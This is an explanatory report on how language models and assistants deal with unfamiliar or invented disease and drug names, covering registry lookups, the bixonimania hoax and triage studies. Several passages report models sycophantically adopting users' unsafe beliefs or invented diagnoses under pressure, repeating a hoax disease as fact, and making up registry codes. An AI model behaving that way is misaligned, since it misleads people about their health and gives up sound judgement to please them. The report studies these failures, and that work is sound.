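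A model may accept a false assumption even when it has the correct information. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes false answers a model gives because it lacks the fact from those it gives despite having the fact encoded, and finds both kinds in several models and datasets. The second kind is sycophancy when it comes from agreeing with the user. Researchers have also studied sycophancy using pairs of names for the same drug. A search can supply a missing fact, but a model that already has the fact may only need a prompt to check the question.

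A model's training text usually contains nothing that contradicts a newly invented name, such as the statement "Casper-Lew Syndrome does not exist". The model's internal state should therefore mark a claim about that name as neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) looks for such a state. The Northeastern researchers behind "candigemia" wrote about a thousand statements linking invented drugs to invented diseases and mixed them with true and false statements about real drugs. They did the same for cities and dictionary words. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

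The activations carried a distinct third signal for statements the model had no basis to judge, and "true" and "false" were not simple opposites. Probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false, even when the researchers let them return "neither". Asking the models directly had a similar problem because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, chose "false" too often.

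A developer who wants to detect unknown names this way should therefore include "neither" from the start. A two-way detector could turn a lack of information about a real disease into a false denial. The study is limited by its short English statements, its fairly small models, and its use of invented names to stand in for real gaps in a model's knowledge. A real disease that appeared twice in the training text may look different from one that never appeared.

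Invented claims can also disturb what a model says about real things. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 100 statements about invented things, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The models often changed more than half of the judgements they had got right without the added text. Statements from well-known fiction generally changed fewer judgements. Few users would send 100 such statements, but someone might paste in a long web page about a fabricated illness.

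A model's support for medical facts seems less stable than its support for some other facts. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated how often a model still supports a statement when considering it alongside other claims it has not ruled out. The typical score across 12 models was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of drugs. Among statements that a model supported equally strongly at first, its support usually shifted more for those with lower scores when a user kept challenging them.

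### Detecting an unknown name from a model's answers and activations

An earlier approach needs no access to activations. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, semantic entropy in its simplest form is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the groups. For ten answers, it is zero if they all have the same meaning and about 1.6 if they are split evenly among five meanings.

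High semantic entropy, which means that a model's answers to the same question vary widely in meaning, suggests that the model is making something up. When asked repeatedly what a protein called STARD10 does, Llama 2 described a different function each time, and all were wrong. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning.

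The method cannot catch a model that makes the same mistake every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) repeats the warning for agreement-based methods in general. This weakness is serious for invented drug names. If the ending of "dimicillin" leads a model to describe a penicillin-type antibiotic in all ten answers, the entropy is zero. The Mount Sinai result on temperature also suggests this weakness.

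Later work has tried to measure the variation better or to avoid the repeated sampling. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes the first approach and still treats incompatible answers to the same question as the symptom. Brzezinka's survey describes probes that estimate semantic entropy directly from activations, and others that use the familiarity signal to flag invented people and things while a model is still writing a long answer.

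In Brzezinka's comparison, semantic entropy calculated from five answers separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below the measures taken from the model's activations before it answered. But semantic entropy was better at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes. A developer might therefore use activations to spot an unfamiliar name and repeated answers to test a claim about a familiar one. Only the company that runs a closed commercial model has access to its activations, so outsiders can use only the repeated answers.

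Even an excellent familiarity detector would not show whether a name is fabricated. Brzezinka's measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones about as well as from invented ones. Jordan syndrome, which is real, and Casper-Lew Syndrome, which is invented, might look equally unfamiliar to a model that was trained on neither name. An assistant could still use such a detector to decide when to look a name up or ask where the user heard it.

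## How to check a name and read an empty result

An assistant that doesn't recognise a name can try other forms of it, ask where the user came across it, look in registries, and then search the medical literature and the news. The first two steps are quick and provide better search terms for the later ones. For example, "Jordan syndrome" is easy to miss in a database, but the gene's name, PPP2R5D, is probably in the user's clinic letter, and searching for it leads to the disease.

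### Other forms of the name and the user's source

A registry may list a condition or drug under a different name from the one the user typed, so the assistant should also try likely misspellings, the full form of an abbreviation, translations, and older and newer names. Polycystic ovary syndrome, for example, has been renamed PMOS. Endometriosis UK expects full adoption only with the 2028 update of the international guideline (*PCOS officially renamed to Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome (PMOS)*, 2026). *Polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, the new name for polycystic ovary syndrome* (Teede, 2026), which announced the name, describes alignment with disease classifications as under way. Until that work ends, a search for "PMOS" could find nothing in a registry that has the condition under its old name.

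Loose matching can also return the wrong disease. Jordan syndrome is Houge-Janssens syndrome 1, and Houge-Janssens syndrome 2 comes from a fault in a different gene, so a search that ignores the number may confuse the two. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes software that matches disease names to entries in OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, and rejects any match that would change a numbered subtype. An assistant that finds only a near match should ask the user whether they mean that condition.

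The user can often help identify the name by saying where it came from. A letter or packet gives the exact spelling, and perhaps a gene, an active ingredient or a diagnostic code. For a drug, the assistant also needs to know the country, since the same brand name can refer to different drugs in different countries. The source also affects how likely the name is to be real. A name from a genetics clinic is probably real, but one that appears only in an advertisement for a cure is much less certain.

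### What the registries cover

No single registry lists every disease or every drug.

| Registry | What it covers | What it misses | How quickly it adds names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-11 | Diseases of all kinds, for health records and statistics | Many rare diseases, which share a broader code | One release a year |
| Orphanet | More than 6,200 rare diseases, with synonyms in several languages | Common diseases | One coding release a year, after expert review |
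| OMIM | Genes and genetic disorders | Most illness without a known genetic cause | Daily edits, but only after someone publishes the finding |
| MONDO | Disease names combined from OMIM, Orphanet and other lists | Most of what those lists lack | About monthly |
| RxNorm | Drugs sold in the United States, with brands linked to ingredients | Foreign brands and many supplements | Weekly |
| DailyMed | Labels of drugs and some other products sold in the United States | Foreign products | Daily, as companies submit labels |
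| National regulators | Drugs approved in one country or region | Most supplements and unapproved products | Usually within days of approval |

An assistant that searched only OMIM would miss more than a third of rare diseases. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, report that 72.2% of rare diseases are genetic and that 63.4% have at least one matching OMIM number.

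The delay is longer than the time between updates, because editors first have to notice a disease and agree on how to describe it. The backlog can be large. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms for electronic health records, gained 3,533 rare diseases after its owner worked with Orphanet to find the ones it lacked, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT to Orphanet Map package Production Release Notes* (2026). The resulting map, published in 2021, contained 5,652 matching entries, so most of those diseases had apparently been missing from SNOMED CT. A review of another 1,025 Orphanet entries took until 2023.

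A search may miss a disease that the registry includes. In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, two clinical experts sort the names that the software failed to match. They can label a name as invalid or invented, as one the software should have matched, as more or less specific than the entry in the list, as a real disease that OMIM doesn't include, or as a formatting failure. Only the first label counts against the name. Differences in specificity are easy to overlook. According to EURO-NMD's *Orpha codes updates*, Orphanet files its entries as groups of disorders, disorders, or subtypes, so a user may name a subtype when the list has only the parent disorder.

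Some real illnesses have no name. Orphanet has a code for rare disorders that remain undiagnosed after full investigation, and a patient might quote that code from a hospital letter.

An assistant need not search every disease list separately. EURO-NMD notes that Orphanet's entries carry cross-references to OMIM, SNOMED CT and several other lists. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes one way to use these links. A language model first picks the disease names out of untidy text. A public lookup service run by the Monarch Initiative, the group behind MONDO, then checks whether they match Orphanet entries.

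An entry for a product proves less than an entry for a disease. DailyMed carries labels for homeopathic remedies and other products the FDA has not approved, so a listing there shows that a company sells the product but not that it works.

### Literature and news

Case reports and trials usually come out before a registry adds the name, so the medical literature is the next place to look. PubMed is the main index of published medical papers, and trial registers cover drugs still in testing. For a new drug such as Hovilpri, the assistant should search for the active ingredient as well as the brand name. News reports are often the fastest source for a renaming, an approval, a recall or the exposure of a hoax.

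These searches still miss names that people say but seldom write in journals, such as "el salto", and a search in English may miss papers in other languages. The searches also return pages that no registry editor has vetted, so a hit needs more checking than a registry entry does.

### Why a model's memory is a poor substitute

A model without a search tool can still answer "Orphanet lists this condition under code so-and-so", but it may be making up the code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by giving them hospital discharge summaries and asking for the SNOMED CT code of each medical term. When the models worked from memory, 11 to 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT. If each distinct code is counted only once,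 the range is 19 to 55%, because the models made up many different codes and repeated most of them only a few times.

The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which has to agree with the digits before it. According to the study's tables, nearly all the nonexistent codes broke this or another formatting rule, so simple software could have caught them. The paper's conclusion puts the figure at about a third, which doesn't fit those tables. Software could not catch outdated codes this way, because each had once been valid. These made up around 4% of the distinct codes.

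Codes are hard to remember because most are arbitrary. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) compares arbitrary codes with gene symbols, which often resemble the gene's full name. After extra training on pairs of terms and identifiers, a model could work out gene symbols it had not seen, but models trained on two sets of arbitrary codes could not work out unseen codes. The paper also cites a finding that GPT-4o gave the right code for only 8% of terms in a standard list of symptoms and signs.

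A made-up code does not show that a model is wrong about the disease. In Born and colleagues' test, false codes were most common for abbreviations of routine blood tests, such as MCV, and a term's rarity made almost no difference. The test also left out drugs. So these percentages don't measure how often a model misjudges whether a condition exists, but they do show that a registry code is no evidence unless the assistant has looked it up.

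Lookup almost eliminated nonexistent codes. When the models had to choose among five entries retrieved from the registry, GPT-5.2 gave none and each Claude model gave one. But many of the real codes were still wrong. On the main measure, which compares the marked text and codes with a reference set, the best model scored 15% with lookup, against 50% for a dictionary-based program. The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers' company sells a rival product and used it to help build the reference set. Regardless of the gap's size, the assistant has to read the entry it finds and compare it with what the user described.

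### What an empty result means

The earlier made-up case had 1,000 unfamiliar names, 950 real and 50 false. Suppose a lookup finds 90% of the real names and 4% of the false ones, rates that are also made up for illustration.

The lookup then finds 855 real names and 2 false ones, so almost every hit is real. It finds nothing for 95 real names and 48 false ones, so about two in three names with an empty result are still real, even though the lookup is quite good.

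In general, let *r* be the share of names that are real, *s* the share of real names that the lookup finds, and *f* the share of false names that it finds. The chance that a name with an empty result is real is

*r*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)].

The answer moves a good deal with the first two numbers. In this table, *f* stays at 4%.

| Real names in 1,000 | Share of real names found | Real names not found | False names not found | Chance that an unfound name is real |
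|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 90% | 95 | 48 | 66% |
| 950 | 70% | 285 | 48 | 86% |
| 950 | 99% | about 10 | 48 | 17% |
| 990 | 90% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 90% | 80 | 192 | 29% |

The second row might describe an assistant that searches one database for the user's spelling and stops. With 950 real names, an empty result makes a name more likely false than real only if the lookup finds at least about 95% of the real ones. The last two rows show why it helps to ask where the name came from. The 990 could be names copied from hospital letters and the 800 names taken from supplement advertisements.

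The share of false names that the lookup finds has little effect on how to read an empty result. If that share rose from 4% to 20%, the chance in the first row would rise from 66% to 70%. The share matters more for hits, since the lookup would return 10 false names instead of 2.

A second search helps only to the extent that it differs from the first. If it found half of the 95 missing real names and none of the 48 false ones, a name that neither search found would be about equally likely to be real or false. But if the second registry took most of its names from the first, it might find only a tenth of the 95, and nearly two in three of the names still missing would be real. Searching MONDO after Orphanet is close to this second case. A search of the news, or for the exact name of a gene, is more likely to add new information.

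### Bixonimania

The example assumes that a lookup seldom finds a false name. This can fail when someone has published pages about the name, as Almira Osmanovic Thunström did with bixonimania. She told Scientific American that the project began as a teaching aid (Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). Few of her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, understood where a language model's information comes from. She knew that much of it came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, and wanted a case they could follow from the first mention of a disease to a chatbot's answer.

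The name "bixonimania" first appeared in a blog post in March 2024. Two preprints (papers posted without peer review) followed on Preprints.org. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went up on 26 April under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a pink discolouration of the eyelids that affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and a computer program that detects it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), went up on 6 May and reports a trial in which four weeks of blue light darkened the skin around the eyes.

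Both papers have the usual parts, including an abstract, statistics and references, but they also state plainly that they are fake. The first includes the sentence "this entire paper is made up" and labels one of its own references as fictional. It also includes thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The second reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both list the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. The lead author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser".

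Other signs take specialist knowledge to spot. The papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red. The second paper reports results for Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not for skin disease. Apart from the joke in the second paper's title, these errors are the only real clues in the two abstracts, so a program that read only the abstracts would have missed the open admissions.

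Chatbots repeated the claims almost immediately. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini blamed it on excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Any chatbot that described the disease that month must have relied on the blog posts or on a paper a few days old. New training data usually takes months to reach a released model, which suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the disease by searching the web.

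Chatbots could bring up bixonimania even when the user had not named it. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. She had expected a filter to keep the preprints out and was surprised to find none. The published accounts give individual replies but no rates, so they don't show how often chatbots picked up the hoax.

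The hoax then entered a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients in India with dark circles under the eyes. Patients with more severe darkening reported more screen time, and the paper's discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light. The false disease fitted this result, which may be why nobody questioned it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the disease look more credible to language models.

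By March 2026 the answers had become inconsistent. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT told Nature bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then said a few days later that it was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. The journal that had published the study of dark circles retracted it after Nature made contact, saying that three of the study's references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease.

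Nature published its report on 7 April 2026. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, citing fabricated content. Several chatbots have since given corrected answers. But for almost two years, anyone who searched for the name could find papers about the disease, and the only warning was inside those papers.

### Data voids and how to judge a hit

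A *data void* is a search term for which only a few pages exist, or only poor ones. A search engine ranks whatever it has, so the first person to write about an unused word supplies most of the results. Bixonimania was an ideal case because nobody else had a reason to use the word. Two joke papers about conjunctivitis would have been lost among thousands of sound ones.

Real conditions can also fall in or near a data void. Banchhor and colleagues contrast roughly 100 indexed articles on dark circles with 150 million search results about treating them. A search for a newly described genetic disease may return only one case report and a page written by a patient's family. Few results therefore don't prove that a condition is a hoax, but an assistant that finds few should not treat the first confidently written page as settled knowledge.

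An assistant can search for a description instead of the name. It could have searched for darkening around the eyes and found an established literature with several recognised names for it, including periorbital hyperpigmentation. It could then have checked whether anyone in that literature, apart from the inventors and those who cited them, had described a form caused by blue light.

Many pages about a condition are weak evidence if they all go back to one source. A search for bixonimania now returns many accounts of the hoax, including OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an incident monitor entry whose text is marked as AI-generated. Most of these accounts derive from Nature's report. Relying on one source does little harm here because the inventor has confirmed the hoax, but a claim that a disease exists needs support from people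 who have seen patients with it and do not depend on one another's papers.

Peer review is a useful sign that a condition is real, but it is not enough. Retraction Watch (2025) describes a case report in the journal Medicine about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics believed the images came from a 2015 April Fools' article on "Tin Man Syndrome". The journal retracted the report in August 2025, and the report's corresponding author conceded that the case was not real but said someone else had supplied the documents. The report called the condition "ectopia cordis interna". Ectopia cordis is a real birth defect in which the heart lies outside the chest, so someone searching loosely could easily have mistaken the fake condition for the real one.

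An assistant can check several things before it relies on such a page:

- whether the full text, and not only the abstract, treats the condition as real
- whether the authors and their institution exist (the editor at Medicine had trouble confirming affiliations across several papers with the same corresponding author)
- whether the journal or server has since retracted or withdrawn the paper, which a copy on another site may not show
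- whether the references lead to papers that support the claim.

The last check has become more important as language models have spread through scientific writing. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in published papers. Some of these references had a plausible title and authors but an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

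The sound of a name is much weaker evidence than any of these. "Antibiomania" sounds at least as improbable as "bixonimania", but it is a real but rare reaction in which an antibiotic triggers an episode of mania. A patient who reported it would need a doctor to review the drug.

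## What to do about symptoms and drugs before the name is settled

Fever with a stiff neck and headache needs urgent care whether the user calls it meningitis, calls it Casper-Lew Syndrome or doesn't name it. An assistant should therefore check for signs of an emergency, and advise the user about them, before it looks up the name.

An unverified name can reasonably make the advice more urgent, but it should not make it less urgent. If a user says their condition weakens the immune system, a fever becomes more worrying, and the assistant should act on that without waiting for confirmation. If the user with seizures writes that "long ones are normal with Jordan syndrome", a seizure of more than five minutes is still an emergency. A history of the same brief seizures for years, with a plan from a clinic, is a better reason not to call an ambulance, and the assistant can ask about that without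 knowing the name.

### How triage by symptoms works

Triage means deciding how soon a person needs care, and it does not require a diagnosis. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) gives models written instructions to go by the most severe signal in the message, not to diagnose, and to choose the higher risk level when unsure between two neighbouring ones. The threshold for raising the risk level is lower for infants, older people, pregnant women and anyone with a weakened immune system.

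The best first step is often to ask a question. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" If the user then mentions weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care. If they only skipped a meal and quickly felt better, brief self-care advice might be enough.

Hua and colleagues gave 269 partial accounts of this kind to 11 models and told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the replies asked instead of recommending some level of care. Some of the errors may be debatable, because GPT-5.5 drafted the benchmark's cases and labels, which a doctoral student and a medical trainee then reviewed. ChatGPT-5.5 answered the dizzy user with self-care tips, then a long list of reasons to call 911, and asked its questions at the very end. A shorter reply could name the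 few signs that mean the user should call 911 now, then ask the one or two questions most likely to change the advice.

The assistant's questions matter because users may not know which details to give. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. The models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

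### How well chatbots judge urgency

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in more than half of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

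The exact figure was 51.6%, and it is less general than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it rests on four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. They reran the reference versions of those four cases on six other models and found that the miss rate depended heavily on the format:

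| How the case was put and answered | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original format: choose a letter from A to D, no questions allowed | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answered in prose | 50% |
| The same patient-style message, answered with one letter | 21% |

All the prose answers that counted as misses told the patient to see someone the same day, and many added conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. A physician who reviewed a sample of the models' answers, including some on these cases, rated 20 of 23 as safe. That makes the 50% less alarming, but conditional advice works only if the user can carry it out, and a single-message test cannot show whether they would.

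Models also recommend more urgent care than users need. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of errors were of this kind, and with the default prompt the models identified only 13% of the cases that people could manage at home. They identified both emergencies every time, but two cases are too few to show that a model is safe. An assistant that sent every user with an unfamiliar diagnosis to hospital would add to this excess urgency.

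A model's confidence is little help in deciding when to be careful. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were and reported high confidence every time.

### When the user supplies a label or reassurance

Reassurance from the user or their family can lower a model's estimate of urgency. When someone in the case played down the symptoms, the odds that ChatGPT Health would shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

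Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, gave 20 models 600 scripted conversations in which a user pressed an unsafe belief over five messages. The models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of replies to the first message, and in 58.5% after the user cited their own past experience. The rate fell to 39.0% when the user said that friends thought the model was overreacting, mostly because many replies became noncommittal. It reached 75.7% after the last message, which demanded agreement. Models agreed most often in conversations about whether to seek care for symptoms. The overall rate varied widely between models, with GPT-5.4-Mini lowest at 21.9%.

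A disease name can have a similar effect on a model's diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases written in the first person. A simulated patient then insisted on a diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. When that diagnosis was wrong, the models adopted it as the most likely one in 23.2% of conversations. When the patient insisted on an invented disease, Gemma-3-27B adopted it in half of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

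But GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned its original leading diagnosis in 24% of the conversations about an invented disease, usually for some third condition. Rejecting a fabricated name is therefore not enough, because the model may still drop a sound explanation of the symptoms. Much of this switching seems to come from the patient's objection itself. When the simulated patient only expressed doubt, without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average.

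The models gave in most often, 43% of the time, to a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and to have been dismissed by doctors for years. Many people with real rare diseases could truthfully say the same, so an assistant should not treat that history as evidence that the user is wrong. It should change its assessment when the user reports a new symptom or test result, not when they just repeat the name more firmly.

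These experiments on disease names measured diagnosis, not urgency. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) came closer, testing seven older open models with simulated patients who exaggerated their symptoms, played them down or arrived with a self-diagnosis. The larger models could usually identify the type of patient but did not reliably correct their urgency ratings for it. Specific questions may help, since "can you finish a sentence without stopping for breath?" leaves less room for playing symptoms down than "how bad is it?"

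### Help that does not depend on the name

An assistant can do a good deal for someone whose diagnosis it cannot identify. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists some low-stakes uses of chatbots, such as translating medical jargon and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. An assistant can help prepare questions without verifying the condition's name, but it needs a verified name to discuss prognosis or treatment.

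| What the user wants | Does it depend on the name? | What to do before the name is settled |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether to get help now | No | Judge by the symptoms and say which changes would make it an emergency |
| To keep track of symptoms | No | Suggest noting when each episode starts, how long it lasts and what came before it |
| To prepare for an appointment | No | Draft questions, such as "What is the full name of my diagnosis, and which test showed it?" |
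| To feel better today | Partly | Offer simple comfort measures, but leave out exercise plans, special diets and medicines that might not suit the condition |
| To know how the illness will progress | Yes | Make no prediction, and ask for the wording in the clinic letter |
| To know how much of a drug to take | Yes | Give no figure, and ask for the active ingredient and strength |
| To combine two medicines | Yes, both names | Do not say that the combination is safe, and suggest a pharmacist |
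| To stop or skip a treatment | Yes | Ask what has changed, and put the user in touch with the prescriber or a pharmacist |

The last row is difficult because "keep taking it" is also advice about an unidentified drug. Stopping a seizure medicine suddenly can cause seizures, so a user who has taken the same tablets for years should usually continue until a professional has checked. But the American traveller who was sold digoxin in Serbia as "Dilacor" needed to stop. The assistant can ask whether the packet, pharmacy or country has changed. If new symptoms began after such a change, the user should speak to a poison centre or pharmacist before the next dose, or call an ambulance if the symptoms are severe.

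### Drug names that mean different things

A wrong guess about a drug is more dangerous than most wrong guesses about a disease, because the user may swallow something on the strength of it. In a 2006 advisory, the FDA listed 18 foreign products that shared a brand name with an American medicine but contained a different active ingredient. These examples come from that list and from the agency's longer list of look-alike names:

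| American name and ingredient | Foreign name and ingredient |
|---|---|
| Flomax: tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate | Flomax in Italy: morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory |
| Norpramin: desipramine, for depression | Norpramin in Spain: omeprazole, for ulcers |
| Rubex: doxorubicin, for cancer | Rubex in Ireland: vitamin C |
| Ambien: zolpidem, for sleep | Ambyen in the United Kingdom: amiodarone, for abnormal heart rhythms |
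| Prozac: fluoxetine, for depression | Prazac in Denmark: prazosin, for high blood pressure |
| Trexall: methotrexate, for cancer, psoriasis and rheumatoid arthritis | Trexol in Mexico: tramadol, for pain |

The comparison used market data from 2003, so some of these products may no longer be sold, and new name clashes will have appeared. The FDA said the lists were probably incomplete. If a name is missing from them, an assistant still cannot assume it has only one meaning.

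Names also cause confusion within one country. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes errors involving Brintellix, an antidepressant, and Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. In 12 reports a patient was given the wrong drug, though none was known to have taken it. In another case a pharmacist confused the two and refused to dispense Brintellix because the patient could not take blood thinners. Products that share a brand name can also have different ingredients. Healthcare Packaging's *FDA warning reminds us of labeling's impact* reports that Maalox Total Relief contained bismuth subsalicylate, a relative of aspirin that can cause bleeding, and relieved different symptoms from other Maalox products.

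### Asking for the ingredient instead of guessing

An assistant that silently corrects the spelling of a drug's name can give dangerous advice. Suppose a user in Mexico asks how often to take Trexol, a painkiller, and the assistant assumes they mean Trexall, a brand of methotrexate. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so the answer would be badly wrong. Accepting a misspelt name as correct can be even more dangerous. If an American misspells Trexall as "Trexol", an assistant that finds an exact match in a Mexican database might describe a drug that people take several times a day. The user might then take methotrexate daily, which can kill at the wrong dose.

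The assistant should never substitute the nearest known name without saying so. Asking "did you mean Trexall?" is better, but a worried user may just say yes. Asking them to read out the active ingredient and strength from the packet is safer. "Two tablets" doesn't give the dose without the strength, and a slow-release tablet may need a different schedule from an ordinary one. If the packet is gone, the prescriber or the pharmacy that dispensed the drug should have a record.

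Pharmacy Times' *Travel Alert* (2008) also advises pharmacists to always ask why a patient takes a medicine, and not to rely on drug references alone. That question would expose the Flomax mix-up, since few people take an anti-inflammatory for their prostate. It helps less with Dilacor, which the FDA lists as a name for diltiazem in the United States, digoxin in Serbia, verapamil in Brazil and barnidipine in Argentina. All four are drugs for the heart or blood pressure, so the user's reason for taking Dilacor may not identify which one they have.

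The ending of a generic name often indicates the class of drug, and it is useful in the same limited way. An unfamiliar name ending in "-cillin" is a good reason to ask about penicillin allergy, but the ending doesn't show that the drug exists or what the dose is. Atenolol and bisoprolol both end in "-olol" because they are beta-blockers, a group of heart and blood-pressure drugs, yet a usual daily dose is 50 to 100 milligrams of atenolol and 5 to 10 milligrams of bisoprolol. Brand names don't have to follow this system.

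### Looking up the drug's limits

Once the assistant knows the drug's active ingredient, it should search for both that and the brand name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in medical exam questions, and the models' scores fell by 1 to 10%. They suspected that the models had seen the original questions in training. Those models are now old, so the drop may be different in current ones.

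The choice of source matters too, because general writing about drugs covers their uses more fully than their contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe). Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked how many of the known uses and contraindications of 574 drugs appeared in different texts. Wikipedia included 20% of the uses and 10% of the contraindications, and PubMed abstracts included 26% and 11%. For the 472 drugs that had an FDA label, the full label included about 24% of the uses and 23% of the contraindications. All these figures are low partly because the reference list often has a narrow subtype where a text gives only the broader disease.

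Small open models showed the same imbalance. In a five-option test by Rayeed and colleagues, accuracy on drug uses rose from 32% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 50% for one with 14 billion. Accuracy on contraindications never exceeded 27%, when guessing would score 20%. These results do not show how the largest current models would do. Giving the models the right text helped. When the drug's label named the condition in question, accuracy on contraindications was 56% with a passage from the label and 40% with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed.

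An assistant should search the whole label, since most of the contraindications found in the labels were outside the section headed "Contraindications". That section alone contained under 3% of the contraindications on the reference list. If the label does not mention the user's condition, the assistant can say so but should not conclude that the drug is safe for them.

### Unknown pills, street drugs and supplements

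The packet can identify a drug only if its label is accurate. According to FDA's *Counterfeit Medicine*, a fake may contain the wrong ingredient, too much or too little of the right one, or none, and overdose deaths related to counterfeits laced with fentanyl, a very strong opioid, have increased. A tablet bought from a dealer or an unlicensed website may be counterfeit even if its colour and markings are right. An assistant can say what a genuine tablet with those markings would contain, but it should add that this does not identify the user's tablet.

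The name of a street drug is even weaker evidence, because it is only what the seller called the drug. The assistant cannot give a safe dose of an unknown substance and should say so plainly, without a lecture. It can still describe the signs of an opioid overdose, which include very slow breathing, blue lips and being unable to wake. Someone who sees these signs should call an ambulance and give naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, if they have it. This advice holds even if the user was told the drug was not an opioid.

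Supplements often look like medicines, but in the United States they can be sold without FDA approval. An assistant can tell almost nothing about the contents from a product name such as "Nerve Calm Plus". The user can read out the ingredients, or take the bottle to a pharmacist, who can check for interactions with any prescribed drugs. The label may not list every ingredient.

Whom the user should contact depends on what has already happened:

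- **An ambulance**, if someone has collapsed, is having a seizure, is struggling to breathe or cannot be woken.
- **A poison centre**, if someone has taken an unknown substance, the wrong drug or too much of the right one, even if they feel well. Some poisons take hours to cause symptoms. In the United States the number is 1-800-222-1222, at any hour.
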